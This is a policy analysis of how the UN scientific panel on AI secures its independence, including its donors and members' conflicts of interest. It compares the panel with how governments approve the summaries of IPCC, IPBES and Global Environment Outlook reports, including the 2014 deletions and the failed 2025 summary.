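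Ressa told the Assembly about further safeguards: continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, clear and limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. The European Union had asked for safeguards like these because it worried that members' employers might gain access to the discussions. Confidentiality protects the members from lobbying, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the other safeguards work.

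Funding is a less obvious way to influence the panel. The July report acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without its donors, the Omidyar Network Fund and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain. At the June meeting, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. There is no sign that any donor attached conditions to its support. But because the panel has to ask for money every year, governments can use their funding decisions to show displeasure, even though they have no say over the text.

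### The test sentence inside the panel

If one working group drafts the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities", members of the other six can read it immediately. Ressa said that any member may challenge wording, add evidence or record that they can't support the wording. A member who knows of safeguards that have improved could propose changing "Safeguards" to "Some safeguards", first in the working group and then in the weekly meeting of the whole panel. If most members prefer the original, it stays, but the objector can refuse to approve the final text and have the disagreement stated at the end of the report.

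A government that would object to a sentence in the panel's draft doesn't know that the sentence is there. If it guesses, it can raise the subject in an Assembly discussion, where its delegate has three minutes and the co-chairs don't have to reply. It could also send a study to a member it knows. Members undertake not to accept instructions, but they may still read evidence. The difference between evidence and instructions can be unclear when a member also has a role in national policy. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Officials there might send him a study simply as evidence, or they might also hint at how they want him to use it.

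After publication the government can complain at the Global Dialogue and hope for different wording the next year.

The published warning is worded differently from the report itself. One section of the July report is headed "Artificial intelligence capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* rewords this as a "central warning" about safeguards. The September press release repeats the point in slightly different words.

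The change from "the ability to measure or govern" to "safeguards" matters because a critic could accept that governments and testers are behind but dispute that technical protections are. Bengio describes the sign-off of the report but doesn't mention web pages or press releases, which many more people will read. An advisory committee that reviewed only the report wouldn't check those either.

### Procedures that nobody has published

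When the Assembly appointed the members in February, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. In June the United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. Bengio explained the sign-off at some length, but neither co-chair said whether it would.

The panel had to invent its procedures because the founding resolution didn't provide any. As Oweke points out, the IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of all member governments that decides the rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation of reports and the role of experts. At the UN panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs do this work. Oweke calls it "a tall order" for 40 people who meet mostly online and mostly don't know the UN. He also sees an advantage, since the panel can design working methods that suit a fast-moving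 subject. Nine days after Oweke's article came out, Ressa told the Assembly that he had named the panel's central question, whether science can stay independent of politics and of the industry that builds AI.

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had not shown how the panel secures its independence. They work at the AI Policy Lab in Umeå, which in 2025 had proposed a scientific board to oversee the panel. Virginia Dignum also sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from people who wanted it to fail. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but objected that readers had to take its independence on trust.

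They wanted the panel to publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching decisions, including the threshold for consensus. Bengio's speech covers some of this and is the fullest public account of how the panel works. But the speech isn't binding, so the members could change the sign-off procedure before the next report without telling anyone. "Sufficient majority" could also mean 21 people or 35.

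The panel had good reason to put its report ahead of formal rules. Its 40 members didn't know one another and had three months to write the report, and negotiating rules might have taken most of that time. This reason will be much weaker in 2027, when the panel will have had more than a year.

Tucker and colleagues also doubted whether the panel needed to present so much agreement. Its task includes documenting disagreements among scientists, yet they thought the report played these down. The criticism is partly unfair, because the report does describe some disputes, such as the widely differing forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. But Ressa's comments support it. She told the Assembly that a group of 40 has to "build toward the center" and that readers would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Some members, then, were more worried than the report suggests, and others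 may have been less worried, but the report doesn't describe either group's views.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report gave most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and less to the harm that existing systems already do. Four of the seven working groups dealt with other matters, but only a published account of how the panel ranked its topics could settle the question of emphasis.

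They also objected that the report warns about companies assessing their own systems but relies on evidence from companies or people close to them. One of their examples is the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. This is a poor example, because the best-known work on this measure, which the report cites, comes from METR, an organisation that tests companies' models and doesn't build its own.

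The panel's use of the International AI Safety Report raises a similar problem. Ressa said the panel had relied on that report's synthesis of impacts and risks, and Bengio leads both bodies. When their findings agree, a government should not count them as two independent assessments.

### Members' interests and donors' money

The members' declarations of interests are not public. The list of members shows that four work for big American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce), but it does not show who owns shares, advises a start-up or has a research grant from a company.

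Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel's secrecy is not unusual, but the panel has no known equivalent of the IPCC's committee. Tucker and colleagues wanted both full publication of declarations and a committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

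The September brief shows why such rules matter. The panel assessed an incident at OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of its main investors. The panel could reasonably want members from these companies to explain how such systems work, and the other members would outnumber them ten to one. But the panel has not said whether they helped to write the brief, or what they would have to do if their employer had a stake in the conclusion.

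Four days after the brief came out, the British news site Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. It matters more whether the panel knew about the conflicts and had dealt with them before a journalist asked. Readers could have judged that for themselves if the panel had published declarations of interest and a policy for handling conflicts.

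The panel names its donors, as the resolution requires, but the July report doesn't state how much each one gave, how much of that was money, or whether there were conditions. Tucker and colleagues noted that it is awkward for three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth to pay for a report that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies. They proposed a common pool, so that no government's contribution would be tied to a particular piece of work, and a firm separation between the scientists and the secretariat, which has its own policy mandate.

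A pool would reduce the suspicion, but governments would still have to pay into it, and some prefer to fund things that carry their name, such as a meeting in their capital. It is also difficult to find anyone in this field without some connection. Tech Policy Press, which published the article by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed below the article that it has also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

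### The 2027 report and the review of the panel

The panel doesn't appear to have published rules of procedure, members' declarations or the results of any outside consultation since July. It has promised "structured consultations" but hasn't given dates or said who may take part.

Because the second Global Dialogue is in May 2027, the panel has about ten months between its first report and its next. That is enough time for a round of outside comments if the panel starts early. The members no longer have to get to know each other or invent a way of working. But they have promised a more complete report, and they have at least half a dozen possible briefs to write as well.

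The Dialogue's new co-chairs were drawing up their plans in November. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggested that they use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for their consultations and for the structure of the meeting. The scientists would then help decide what governments discuss. Governments could still use the consultations to tell the panel what they want from it, but they would need to do so well before May if they hoped to affect the report.

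The General Assembly may change the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The UN describes the second Dialogue as coinciding with this review, but the session opens later. By then, governments will have had the new report for about four months, along with any briefs the panel has published. The review also falls in the middle of the members' terms of office, so any new rules could apply to people who accepted the job under the old ones.

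Governments could use the review to give themselves a formal role in the panel's work. They could instead stay out of the drafting and require the panel to publish its procedures, its members' interests and the amounts it receives from donors. The United Kingdom has already asked for the procedures, and Pakistan told the Assembly in June that the panel's credibility would depend on its "independence, transparency, and methodological rigor". The panel could publish its procedures and declarations of interests without waiting for the Assembly, which would give governments one less reason to change the panel's terms.

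## How governments approve the summaries of climate and biodiversity reports

Governments that want a formal role in the UN panel's work can point to the IPCC, which gives governments a role at almost every stage. Member governments decide what a report will cover, propose many of its authors, comment on drafts and agree on every sentence of the summary, but they leave the chapters to the scientists. IPBES, the biodiversity platform, works similarly but has a separate elected committee to oversee the science. Critics say that approval lets governments weaken findings they dislike. Defenders answer that it commits governments to the findings, and that anyone can still read the chapters.

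### From the outline to the chapters

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it (mitigation). Each produces a report of more than 1,000 pages with a summary of about 30. A shorter synthesis report then combines the three.

Under IPCC procedures (IPCC, 2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts and officials draft an outline. The plenary then decides whether to go ahead, and settles the outline, schedule and budget. Delegates already argue over words at this stage. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) reports that some have opposed references to "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. But the outline contains only chapter titles and brief points, so the report's authors still have a lot of freedom.

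Governments elect the Bureau for each assessment cycle, including the co-chairs who lead the working groups. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members then propose authors. The Bureau members for each working group select the authors and can also choose experts whom nobody proposed. A government's nominee can therefore help write the report, not just comment on it.

Outside experts review the first draft of the chapters, and governments join them for the second. Each government has at least eight weeks to send a single combined set of comments. The authors must consider the comments but don't have to accept them. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can often trace a change to the comment that prompted it, which readers of the International AI Safety Report can't do.

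Governments accept the finished chapters as a whole, without going through the text, and the cover must describe the report as "not approved in detail". The authors may still have to edit the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary, and must list these changes in writing. Governments therefore have some influence over the chapters, although the rules allow only grammatical and minor editorial changes and those needed for consistency.

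### Inside an approval session

The working group's co-chairs are responsible for the draft summary and write it with a small team of chapter authors. Governments send written comments, the team revises the draft, and government delegates then meet for about a week, or two weeks if the session is online. The delegates go through the text on a screen, sentence by sentence, while the people who wrote each passage sit on the podium.

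Delegates propose new wording, and the authors say whether it fits the chapters. This protects well against false statements, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a finding without the authors' consent. It protects much less against omissions, since a summary can leave out an awkward finding and still be consistent with the chapters.

A sentence passes without a vote when no delegate asks to speak. If a few delegations are unhappy, the chair may send them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. For bigger disputes, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any new wording goes back to the plenary, where delegates can reopen the argument. If they can't settle it, they delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote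 or in the report of the meeting.

Governments seldom want to be named in a footnote as objectors. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes a session in 1995 at which the Saudi delegate, Mohammad Al-Sabban, objected to wording from a side meeting that his delegation had missed. When the lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, Al-Sabban told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

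Every government has the same right to object, but a small group makes most of the interventions. An average of 111 governments attended the sessions that approved the synthesis reports, and most countries sent a single delegate, who can't sit in the plenary and a contact group at the same time. Hughes also counted interventions in published records of the sessions that approved the three working groups' summaries in 2021 and 2022. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 percent of the interventions.

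### The two elected committees at IPBES

In the IPCC, the Bureau oversees both the organisation and the science. IPBES divides this work between its Bureau, which handles administration, and its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which handles science. The governments in its plenary elect both. Governments propose the panel's members, but according to IPBES's *Guidance on nomination and selection of MEP members* (2017), the plenary elects them for their personal expertise, and they don't represent their regions.

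| Step | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing authors | Governments, observer organisations, Bureau members | Governments and expert organisations |
| Selecting authors | Bureau of the working group | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel |
| Overseeing the drafting | Co-chairs of the working group | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel |
| Accepting the chapters | Governments, as a whole | Governments, as a whole |
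| Approving the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments, line by line |

Requests for new assessments go to the two IPBES committees, which rank them and report to the plenary. If the plenary agrees in advance, the committees can start an assessment themselves once the detailed planning is done, as long as it stays within the approved budget and timetable. They also certify that the authors followed the correct procedures before governments consider the result.

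IPBES rules limit the expert panel's freedom in choosing authors. The panel must choose from lists of nominees, and no more than 20 percent of those it selects may be nominated by organisations, so at least 80 percent are government nominees.

The IPBES rules define approval of a summary as "detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus". The report's authors must also attend, to check that any changes match the chapters. Pouget and colleagues thought that IPBES governments typically examine summaries in less detail than IPCC governments do, which may be true in practice.

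Both IPBES committees make decisions as well as give advice. One chooses the authors, and both can decide whether work goes ahead. Governments advise by commenting on draft chapters, but they also control the budget and the text of the summary.

The IPCC also publishes occasional technical papers, on which governments only advise. Governments comment on the drafts, but the authors and the Bureau settle the text, and the Bureau can add a footnote about a view that the paper doesn't adequately reflect. The International AI Safety Report treats its government nominees in a very similar way. The technical papers summarise findings from earlier assessments that governments have already accepted, whereas the IPCC requires government approval for summaries of new findings.

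### What governments removed in 2014

The best-documented case of deletion is the mitigation summary that governments approved in Berlin in April 2014. They deleted figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by region and by countries' income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and they disagreed about which countries should have to cut emissions. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had binding targets. Several developed countries wanted to replace that division with income groups, while some fast-growing developing countries wanted to keep it.

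The written comments on the draft show how hard it is to separate science from national interests in such a dispute. China complained that the summary concentrated on emissions from 2000 to 2010, when its own had grown quickly, and neglected population and longer trends. The complaint suited China's negotiating position, but it was also scientifically reasonable, because the choice of starting year affects which countries appear most responsible. Another reviewer called a statement about developed countries' historical responsibility "biased and factually incorrect".

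A contact group failed to resolve the problem in three days, and the delegates then removed the figures and related text. Opponents of using the income groups said they worried that negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new agreement.

Governments also cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist mainly responsible for the section, wrote to the working group's co-chairs within days. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments had found the deleted passages inconsistent with their positions in the climate negotiations, but had not questioned the science. The co-chairs called his questions "relevant and important" in their reply, IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014).

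A co-chair and leading authors made the dispute public in a series of articles in the journal *Science*, where they discussed the deleted material and printed the missing figures, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). Scientists could therefore see what governments had removed, but the official summary still didn't contain it.

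### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries, four from the IPCC's fourth assessment and four from its fifth. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. The researchers also calculated how many words were deleted for every word added.

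| Summary | Growth in length | Words deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth assessment, physical science | 25% | 7 |
| Fourth assessment, impacts | 17% | 47 |
| Fourth assessment, mitigation | 53% | 11 |
| Fourth assessment, synthesis | 31% | 17 |
| Fifth assessment, physical science | 20% | 13 |
| Fifth assessment, impacts | 25% | 12 |
| Fifth assessment, mitigation | 27% | 33 |
| Fifth assessment, synthesis | 35% | 9 |

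The two summaries with the most deletion, the 2014 summary on mitigation and the 2007 summary on impacts, came out of unusually bitter sessions. At the 2007 session, a lead author reportedly walked out because delegates had reduced the stated certainty of a finding after China and Saudi Arabia objected.

Sensitive passages grew more often than they shrank during approval. In the 2013 physical science summary, the text on the apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 to 128 words, and the text on total emissions since industrialisation grew from 145 to 275. The result sometimes depended on the session. A box on the level of climate change that would count as dangerous grew by a third in the 2014 impacts summary, but governments deleted a similar box from the synthesis report later that year.

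Mach and colleagues examined all 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the session, mostly in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The researchers assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of 11. The earlier revisions were more often about clarity and scientific rigour, while those made in the session more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. This suggests that governments have most of their influence through ordinary review, before they negotiate the wording.

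The study is good evidence that deletion is the exception, but weaker evidence that approval leaves the message intact, because length is a poor guide to meaning. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27 percent even though governments removed figures and most of a section. Adding one word can also change the meaning more than adding a paragraph. At the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to add "unabated" to references to emissions or fossil fuels, so that the text would not apply to fuels burned with carbon capture. Under the study's method, a change like this could count as an improvement in clarity.

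One of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the 2014 impacts summary. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, he called the approval process "a little jewel". His experience helped the team understand why each change was made, but an outsider might have classified some changes less generously.

Comparing the draft with the final version cannot measure self-censorship, which De Pryck also mentions. If authors soften a sentence before governments first see it, its draft and final wording may be identical.

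### Weaker findings or firmer commitments

John Houghton, a former IPCC co-chair, wrote in 2007 that governments had never changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. Stavins's account makes it hard to believe the same of later sessions. Most researchers who have studied the approval process now accept that politics affects the text, but they disagree about how much harm this does.

Authors have some power over the text that governments approve. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. A threat like this works because governments want scientists' names on the summary, but it wouldn't work if authors used it often.

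Scientists can also defend a summary by preparing for objections. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC's reports, describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions during the approval of the 2013 physical science summary. The chapter's authors had expected this from review comments and rumours, and had taken care to support each sentence in the chapter. The carbon budget was the last part of the summary that governments approved. They could then use it in negotiations without arguing again about whether the IPCC had endorsed it.

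Defenders of the approval process say that it commits governments to the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. Diplomats generally expect governments not to dispute an approved finding in later climate talks.

The commitment governments make by approving a summary has limits. In 2018, after governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put a statement in the meeting's record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". Two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference. Still, the American statement suggests that approval commits governments to some degree, because a government that had only commented on a draft would have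 had less reason to distance itself from the result.

The chapters are a safeguard for specialists, who can look up what governments left out of the summary, but they help other readers less. An author told Hughes that almost nobody reads a whole chapter except reviewers, fellow scientists and students. Governments can therefore strongly influence the public message without changing the chapters.

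Most findings probably remain sound after governments approve them, and some gain useful examples and explanations. The risk that approval will weaken a finding is greatest when it bears directly on a negotiation in progress, which is also when negotiators most need the finding from a source other than their opponents.

### The test sentence under consensus

Suppose the UN panel adopted the IPCC's rules, and its draft summary contained the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities". A government that disliked the sentence would object in its written comments. Before the session, the authors could add evidence, change the wording or prepare to defend it.

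In the session, the government's delegate might ask how the authors compared safeguards with capabilities. If the chapter used no common measure, the authors might propose "Some safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities". Another delegate might then ask which safeguards, and a third might want a sentence on recent improvements. A huddle could turn the original eight-word sentence into a paragraph that was more accurate but harder to quote.

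The authors could reject "Safeguards are keeping pace" if the chapter contradicted it. They would find it harder to reject "Safeguards have improved", which might be true. Replacing the original sentence with that one would remove the warning from the summary without introducing an error.

If the objecting government refused every version, the others could keep the sentence and record the objection. This would put pressure on a government that stood alone and disliked the publicity, but less on ten governments that were proud of their position. On the last night, with dozens of sentences still to approve, the chair might let the delegates delete the disputed one. Under the two-thirds rule in the Oxford proposal, by contrast, ten objectors on a full council of 40 could neither remove the sentence nor block the report.

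The chapter would still contain the finding, perhaps with a more careful explanation of the evidence. Governments can also fail to agree on any summary, as they did with the latest Global Environment Outlook, the UN's general assessment of the environment.

### The dispute over when to publish

In the IPCC's most serious recent dispute, governments have been unable to agree when the three main reports of the seventh assessment should appear, although the authors are already writing them.

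Governments agreed on the reports' outlines in early 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* called this a significant step forward, but noted that they had not set a timetable and had postponed a decision on an expert meeting about tipping points and other high-impact events. The Bureau selected the authors that August, so they started work without knowing their deadlines.

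The disagreement is about the second global stocktake, a review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to finish in late 2028. Some governments want all three reports that year so that the review can use them. Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029, arguing that the IPCC shouldn't arrange its science around a political calendar. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, describes the 2028 schedule as unprecedentedly compressed, with less than three years allowed after the selection of authors.

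Late reports would leave the stocktake with older evidence, but rushing them would give authors and reviewers less time, which especially affects countries with few experts. A government that expects the reports to strengthen demands for deeper emission cuts could also argue for more time simply to delay them.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed, for the sixth session in a row, to agree on the timetable. They did narrow the choice to four options, all of which would publish the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two options would complete all three reports by September or October 2028, and the other two in February or July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so under even the fastest option, only one of the three would be published before then.

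The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting. It resumed online at the start of December, and on 4 December governments agreed on a 2027 budget but again put off deciding on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Governments can affect a report's influence just by failing to agree on when it should come out, which is easy when decisions require consensus. No one in this dispute has asked the climate authors to change a finding, but they will enter 2027 with funding and no agreed dates for their reports. The UN panel on AI is less exposed to this because the General Assembly has told it to report every year.

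## The two advisory groups of the Global Environment Outlook

The Global Environment Outlook is a general assessment of the environment that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published since 1997. For the last two editions, UNEP took political advice from a group made up mostly of government nominees and scientific advice from a second group. Neither group could rewrite the chapters. In October 2025, governments failed for the first time to agree on the summary for policymakers, and UNEP published the seventh edition without one.

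### How the sixth edition divided the advice

Delegates from more than 100 governments settled the structure of the sixth edition in Berlin in October 2014. An intergovernmental and stakeholder group would keep the report relevant to policy, and a Scientific Advisory Panel would be responsible for its scientific quality. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 6 Supporting Information* (2014) lists the groups' tasks and bars anyone from serving on more than one advisory body.

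Governments appointed members of the intergovernmental group to represent their countries. Business, environmental organisations and other interested parties had a few seats. Governments and other organisations could also nominate scientists for the scientific panel, but UNEP selected the members after letting governments review the provisional list.

On paper, the scientific panel had much more than an advisory role. It would choose the authors and the review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments. Governments, reviewers and authors could dispute the science, but the panel's scientists would make "the final determination".

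The intergovernmental group's main task was the summary. Lead authors drafted it under the group's "guidance and leadership", and all governments then negotiated the text. According to UNEP's *The GEO-6 Process*, the group met seven times in person and held monthly online meetings for more than two years. The scientific panel's co-chairs attended the summary's drafting meeting only as observers. Ninety-five governments adopted the summary in January 2019 after four days of talks.

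The two groups' work overlapped. The intergovernmental group could recommend improvements to "both methodology and content", and the scientific panel's terms contain the same phrase. Planning meetings with both groups in 2016 produced the report's outline and a list of recommended co-chairs and lead authors. So government representatives had some influence over who wrote the chapters, although the 2014 terms had given that choice to the scientists.

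### New rules for the seventh edition

A meeting of governments, experts and other interested parties adopted new procedures in September 2022. UNEP's *Background document on institutional arrangements of existing science-policy interfaces* (2023) reproduces the main provisions. The two groups became the Intergovernmental and Multi-stakeholder Advisory Group and the Multidisciplinary Expert Scientific Advisory Group. UNEP's executive director appoints the members of both.

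Governments and accredited organisations may nominate people to either group. Scientific institutions and groups of assessment experts may also nominate candidates for the scientific group, which has 30 members serving as individuals. UNEP gives two figures for the membership of the intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder group. The background document gives 39, while the *Intergovernmental and Multi-stakeholder Advisory Group (IMAG)* page gives 35, made up of 25 experts from member states and ten representatives of other interests.

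| Task | Sixth edition: intergovernmental group | Sixth edition: scientific panel | Seventh edition: intergovernmental group | Seventh edition: scientific group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Helped plan the outline | Helped plan the outline | Advises on the draft scope | No specific task |
| Authors | Helped recommend lead authors | Selects them, under the 2014 terms | Advises the executive director, who decides | Advises on selection |
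| Review | May recommend changes to content | Picks review editors and settles disputed science | Advises on choosing reviewers | Oversees scientific integrity and gives a final opinion |
| Summary | Leads the drafting | Co-chairs observed the drafting meeting | No specific task | Checks credibility and rigour |

The new rules reduced the scientists' formal power. The executive director now decides who writes the report, with advice from the intergovernmental group. The rules merely encourage that group to consult the scientific one first. The intergovernmental group also advises on the choice of the scientific group's members. The scientific group's list of functions does not include the right to settle scientific disputes.

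The intergovernmental group lost its leading role in the summary and did much of its work at the start. At its first meeting, in October 2022, it commented on the draft scope. UNEP's *Intergovernmental and Multi-stakeholder Advisory Group (IMAG)* (2023) lists the agenda for the following February, which included advice on the main policy questions and on what kinds of additional authors the report needed. The start is a sensible time to ask officials what they want to know, because the authors can still look for the answers.

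The two groups might give contradictory advice. For example, one might tell an author to give a subject more space while the other warns that the evidence is limited. The groups could compare their advice at a joint meeting in March 2023, which UNEP's *Outcomes Document* (2023) covers. The procedures also provide for a coordination group, where the leaders of both groups meet the report's co-chairs, UNEP staff and the officers who run the government meetings.

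At least one person, Lorenzo Ciccarese of ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, sat on the scientific group and also chaired the meetings where governments decide on the scope and the summary. The sixth edition's ban on double membership wouldn't have prevented this, because the government meeting is a decision-making body, not an advisory one. Someone in both roles can explain the science to delegates, but also helps judge a process that they partly run.

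### What neither group could do to the chapters

The 2022 procedures give neither advisory group, nor governments collectively, the power to write, amend or approve a chapter. Governments accept the full report "as a matter of formality and without discussion of content", as long as the validation shows that everyone followed the procedures.

In the University of Leeds' *Discussing global environmental assessments and progress on GEO-7*, a member of the scientific group said that its members advised on the process and, unlike authors, didn't provide content. They looked at whether chapters had enough reviews, how rigorously authors derived their key statements, and whether the report included diverse voices. At the end, the group gives UNEP's chief scientist an opinion on the scientific credibility of the whole process. A negative opinion could probably delay the report, because governments'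 acceptance depends on validation, but it couldn't change a finding.

An AI panel with these rules could discuss the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities" at several stages. A government could use the intergovernmental group to ask early on for the report to cover recent improvements in safeguards. The scientific group could ask how the authors had measured progress in safeguards and in capabilities. If the authors still thought the evidence supported the sentence, it would stay in the chapter. The government's main power would come later, when it could refuse to accept the sentence in the summary.

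### The October 2025 meeting in Nairobi

Governments met at UNEP's headquarters for five days in late October 2025 to approve the seventh edition's summary, which required consensus. The fullest news account is eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, a story by the news agency AFP, which had seen the minutes.

Saudi Arabia and the United States, both major oil producers, opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries, not named in the story, objected to wording on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. As the talks closed, the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other countries complained of "diversion attempts" in a joint statement, without identifying anyone.

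The United States took little part until the end. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report and former head of both the IPCC and IPBES, told the BBC that the Americans had stayed away from the meeting, then joined by teleconference to say they could not agree with most of the report, including its treatment of climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies (quoted in The Energy Mix, *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, 2026). Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, recalled that the American delegation was "quite quiet" and spoke only at the very end.

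The timing matters because authors can reword a disputed sentence but can do very little about an objection to most of the report raised on the last day. Still, the American statement may not have been decisive, since the minutes show that governments were already divided over several subjects. Even without the United States, any agreement would have had to satisfy Saudi Arabia on fossil fuels and other countries on gender and subsidies.

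Watson and Andersen responded differently. Watson said a small number of countries had "basically just hijacked the process". He also defended the disputed finding in public, telling reporters that the world had to eliminate fossil fuels over the coming decades and that progressive governments would need to take the lead. Andersen called the outcome regrettable but defended countries' right to dissent. She said the report's integrity remained beyond question and hoped the failure would not set a precedent. Watson could be blunter than Andersen, who heads a UN agency and has to keep working with the governments that objected.

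### What UNEP published in December

UNEP launched the full report, *A Future We Choose*, on 9 December 2025, during the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi. According to IISD, the report is about 1,240 pages long, and UNEP issued an executive summary and key messages with it. Readers therefore still had short versions, but governments had not approved them.

The change is visible in the acknowledgements. In the sixth edition, UNEP thanked donors for making possible the report and its "accompanying Summary for Policymakers". The equivalent sentence in the seventh edition refers to an "accompanying Executive Summary".

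The disagreement continued at the Assembly, where almost all the world's governments are members. Delegates couldn't agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions. IISD reported that they eventually left it out of the decision on UNEP's medium-term strategy, which guides the agency's work. The Ministerial Declaration did welcome the report's launch, according to Mountain Research Initiative's *UN Environment Assembly Agrees on 11 Resolutions for a Resilient Planet*. In 2019, by contrast, UNEP presented the Assembly with a summary that 95 governments had already adopted.

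### What the two groups protected

The report came out six weeks after governments blocked the summary, and it still made the case for transforming the world's energy system. This was partly because the objecting governments could withhold agreement only from the summary, which was the governments' own document, and had no right to debate the scientists' chapters.

The rule that governments accept the chapters without going through the text did more to protect them than the separation of political and scientific advice into two groups. Governments also accept IPCC chapters this way, and the IPCC has no such pair of groups. A single mixed committee with no power over the text would have left the chapters just as safe in October.

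The separation probably helped indirectly, by making the assessment harder to attack as biased. Thirty scientists from all the UN's regions, most of whom had no part in the negotiations, had overseen the choice of authors, the reviews and the use of evidence. The reported objections were to the report's content, not to how UNEP had carried out the assessment. That is only weak evidence, because a government that rejects most of a report has little need to question its peer review too.

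The intergovernmental group was supposed to bring the report closer to what governments needed, but its advice couldn't guarantee their consent. Its 25 member-state experts came from a small minority of the countries entitled to negotiate the summary, and even those countries hadn't promised to approve it. An official who approves of a topic in the outline doesn't know what the authors will find, and may have left the job by the time they find it. The group advised on the scope in 2022, and the United States changed presidents before governments met to negotiate the summary.

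UNEP could give the intergovernmental group back its leading role in drafting the summary. Its members would then find out earlier which sentences their governments couldn't accept. Had they had that role this time, they might have settled the wording on gender or subsidies before October. The success of 2019 supports this, although one success and one failure don't prove much. Early drafting would have helped less with fossil fuels. Governments that oppose a phase-out in climate and plastics talks were unlikely to accept one here just because their officials had seen a draft.

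### Does a report need governments' agreement?

Some defenders of government approval would argue that the seventh edition lost much of its standing, even though it kept its scientific value. Governments lacked the sense of ownership that, as De Pryck notes, approval gives them at the IPCC. An executive summary may explain the findings just as clearly, but a government can dismiss it as the opinion of UNEP and its experts.

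The Assembly's failure to agree on how to use the report seems to support this view. Without an approved summary, supporters could not argue that governments had accepted the main findings only weeks before. They had to ask governments to endorse conclusions that some had just refused to accept.

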